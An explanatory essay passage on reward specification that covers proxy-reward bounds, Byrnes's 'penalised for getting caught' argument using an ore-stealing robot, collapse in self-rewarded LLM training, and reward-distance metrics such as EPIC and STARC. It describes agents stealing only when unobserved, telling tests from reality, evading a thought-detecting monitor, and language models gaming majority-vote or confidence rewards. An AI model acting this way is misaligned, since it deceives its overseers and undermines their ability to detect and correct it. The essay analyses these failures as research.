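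The bound depends heavily on the values of V†, ε and *p*. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the divergence is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is much less than developers could supply. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they estimate that identifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, it reaches terabytes only if ε is extraordinarily small.

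The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but human preferences are much more regular. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that a group may be about as hard to reach as a single outcome. This is plausible for narrow groups. But if the agent could learn that almost any future with a safely running grid is acceptable, that broad group would be easy to reach and 1/p would be close to 1.

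Two proposed remedies are to limit how hard the agent optimises and to keep updating the reward. Under mild conditions, an agent optimising a proxy with very little information can still provably improve on random behaviour if it stays close enough to that behaviour. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version. But such limits also reduce what the agent can achieve.

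### Honesty and not being caught

Updating the reward helps only if someone notices what went wrong. Byrnes objects that rewards based on visible behaviour penalise an agent for getting caught rather than for stealing. That objection therefore applies here too, and larger penalties don't remove it.

Suppose the ore robot gains 0.1 each time it steals ore, and the manager, who catches one theft in twenty, penalizes it 1 for each theft she catches. An honest robot gets 0, and one that steals indiscriminately averages 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 per theft. If she raises the penalty to 10, the indiscriminate robot averages −0.4 per theft and the honest robot does better. But a robot that steals only when it knows she isn't looking still gets 0.1 per theft, however large the penalty is.

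Byrnes concludes that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way would seem cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave. He is mainly concerned with future systems that learn the way brains do, but thinks the argument would apply to language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

One objection is that the manager can make it hard for the robot to tell when she is watching. With hidden cameras and a penalty of 10, the robot can't tell when dishonesty is safe, so it does best by being honest. This works as long as the robot can't find the cameras, and it becomes less reliable as the robot gets better at telling tests from real situations.

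Another objection is that agents don't pursue reward directly. A robot punished for theft before it understood what the manager could see might come to dislike taking any ore. If it never stole, it would never find out that careful theft is rewarded. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn this eventually, but that requires some successful thefts during training, or a planner that reasons its way to them. The claim is therefore stronger about what the reward favours than about what every agent will learn.

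The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports part of this objection. The model was rewarded for cheating in both conditions, but what else it learned depended on whether the instructions had permitted cheating. So the rewarded behaviour doesn't by itself determine an agent's values, at least in a model that has already learned from human text. This is only partly reassuring, because the reward didn't favour the better set of values either.

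Byrnes's alternative, a reward that depends partly on the agent's thoughts, would also rely on a proxy, such as the output of a program that identifies thoughts of stealing. Training against that output could teach the agent to think about theft in ways the program doesn't recognise.

### Scores from the learner itself

Some developers avoid outside judgments by training a language model with rewards for its confidence or for agreement among its answers. To reward agreement, they ask the model the same question many times and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one, so no one has to supply the correct answer.

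Suppose a model answers 100 problems. On 60 of them, its most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, it gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer more often. Its accuracy is (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.3)/100, or 42 per cent. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, its accuracy rises to 60 per cent, and the average reward rises to 1 on all 100 problems, including the 40 it now always gets wrong.

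*TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) used majority voting to roughly triple the AIME 2024 competition score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) instead rewarded a model's confidence, measured by how far its next-word predictions were from treating all words as equally likely. The resulting model did about as well on mathematics as one trained with correct answers.

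Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that majority voting at first kept pace with training on correct answers. Later, accuracy suddenly collapsed while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give the same answer to every question, which produces perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues saw a related failure when they measured confidence with a fixed copy of the model. The model being trained learned to add to its response a problem it had already solved, which raised its average confidence. Measuring confidence with the current version of the model prevented this in their experiments.

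The usual explanation is that these rewards sharpen what the model already tends to do. They help when its most common or most confident answers are usually right, but they can't correct an error it makes consistently. Stopping early or regularly checking the model against a small set of known answers can catch a collapse, though the second method brings back an outside judgment.

Even a real rise in accuracy may reveal little about the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model probably already had useful habits, such as reasoning in code, that almost any training of this kind brought out.

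### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If neither the designer nor the agent can supply a sound score, one could try to infer it from what people do. But rewards don't appear directly in any data, as Joar Skalse points out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, so every method of learning them has to assume something about how they relate to behaviour or feedback.

Suppose engineers watch a human driver stop at the ore seam on her way from the ridge to the charger. By the robot's break-even values, she must value the ore at 0.09 or more if her discount factor is 0.9, and at 0.25 or more if it is 0.5. The engineers can't tell her discount factor from this choice. She may not discount by a constant fraction at each step, and she may have reached the seam by taking a wrong turn.

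Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But uncertainty about the ore's value does matter. If a new seam delays charging by two steps instead of one, the driver should stop there only if she values the ore at 0.17 or more, with γ = 0.9. Her earlier choice showed only that she valued it at 0.09 or more, so the engineers can't tell from it whether she should stop.

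*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks whether a method can still learn a good reward when its assumptions are slightly wrong. No one can model human behaviour perfectly, so a method that fails after small errors would be of little use. To answer this, researchers need to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

The difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how differently they make an agent behave. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for ore are very close, but a robot that cares only about ore would collect it under the first and avoid it under the second. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart, but the robot would behave the same way under both.

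*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a better measure, called EPIC. It first removes the effect of any shaping. Leaving out actions for simplicity, the adjusted reward is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for all moves out of state *s*, and M is the average over all moves. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

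D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, and 1 when the correlation is −1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance is a pseudometric, so two different rewards can be at distance 0 if they are equivalent.

Suppose the robot can be on the slope or at the charger. One reward gives 1 for every move that ends at the charger. A second reward adds shaping to the first, with a potential of 2 at the charger and 0 on the slope. With γ = 0.9 and all four moves weighted equally, the numbers are as follows.

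| Move | First reward | With shaping | Either one, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope to slope | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Slope to charger | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Charger to slope | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The original rewards look different, but after adjustment they are identical, so their distance is 0. EPIC also puts an upper limit on *regret*, the amount an agent loses under one reward by following the best policy for the other. In experiments in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

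EPIC's main omission is the environment's dynamics. Suppose the robot stays at the charger once it docks, so the move from charger to slope never happens. Changing the first reward for that move from 0 to 4 has no effect on any policy, but it produces an EPIC distance of about 0.56.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose two rewards both give 100 for the impossible move. The first also gives 1 for moving from the slope to the charger, the second gives −1 for that move, and everything else earns 0. The first reward sends the robot to the charger and the second keeps it away, yet the EPIC distance between them is only about 0.002 because the 100 dominates the correlation. The limit on regret still holds, but it is almost useless here because it grows with the overall size of the reward, including the 100 that no robot can collect.

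Learned rewards make the problem worse. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates these rewards on moves outside their training data, where they may be inaccurate.

*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. A distance is sound if, whenever two rewards are close, using one in place of the other loses little compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. STARC's distances are sound, and they ignore impossible moves because they take into account what actually follows each action. But using them requires knowing how the environment works, and a distance calculated for one mine may not hold at another.

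Measuring any of these distances also requires the true reward. Researchers can write one for a simulated world and use it to test whether a method of learning rewards comes close to it. The mine's engineers have only the driver's choices and the manager's complaints, so they can't measure the distance.
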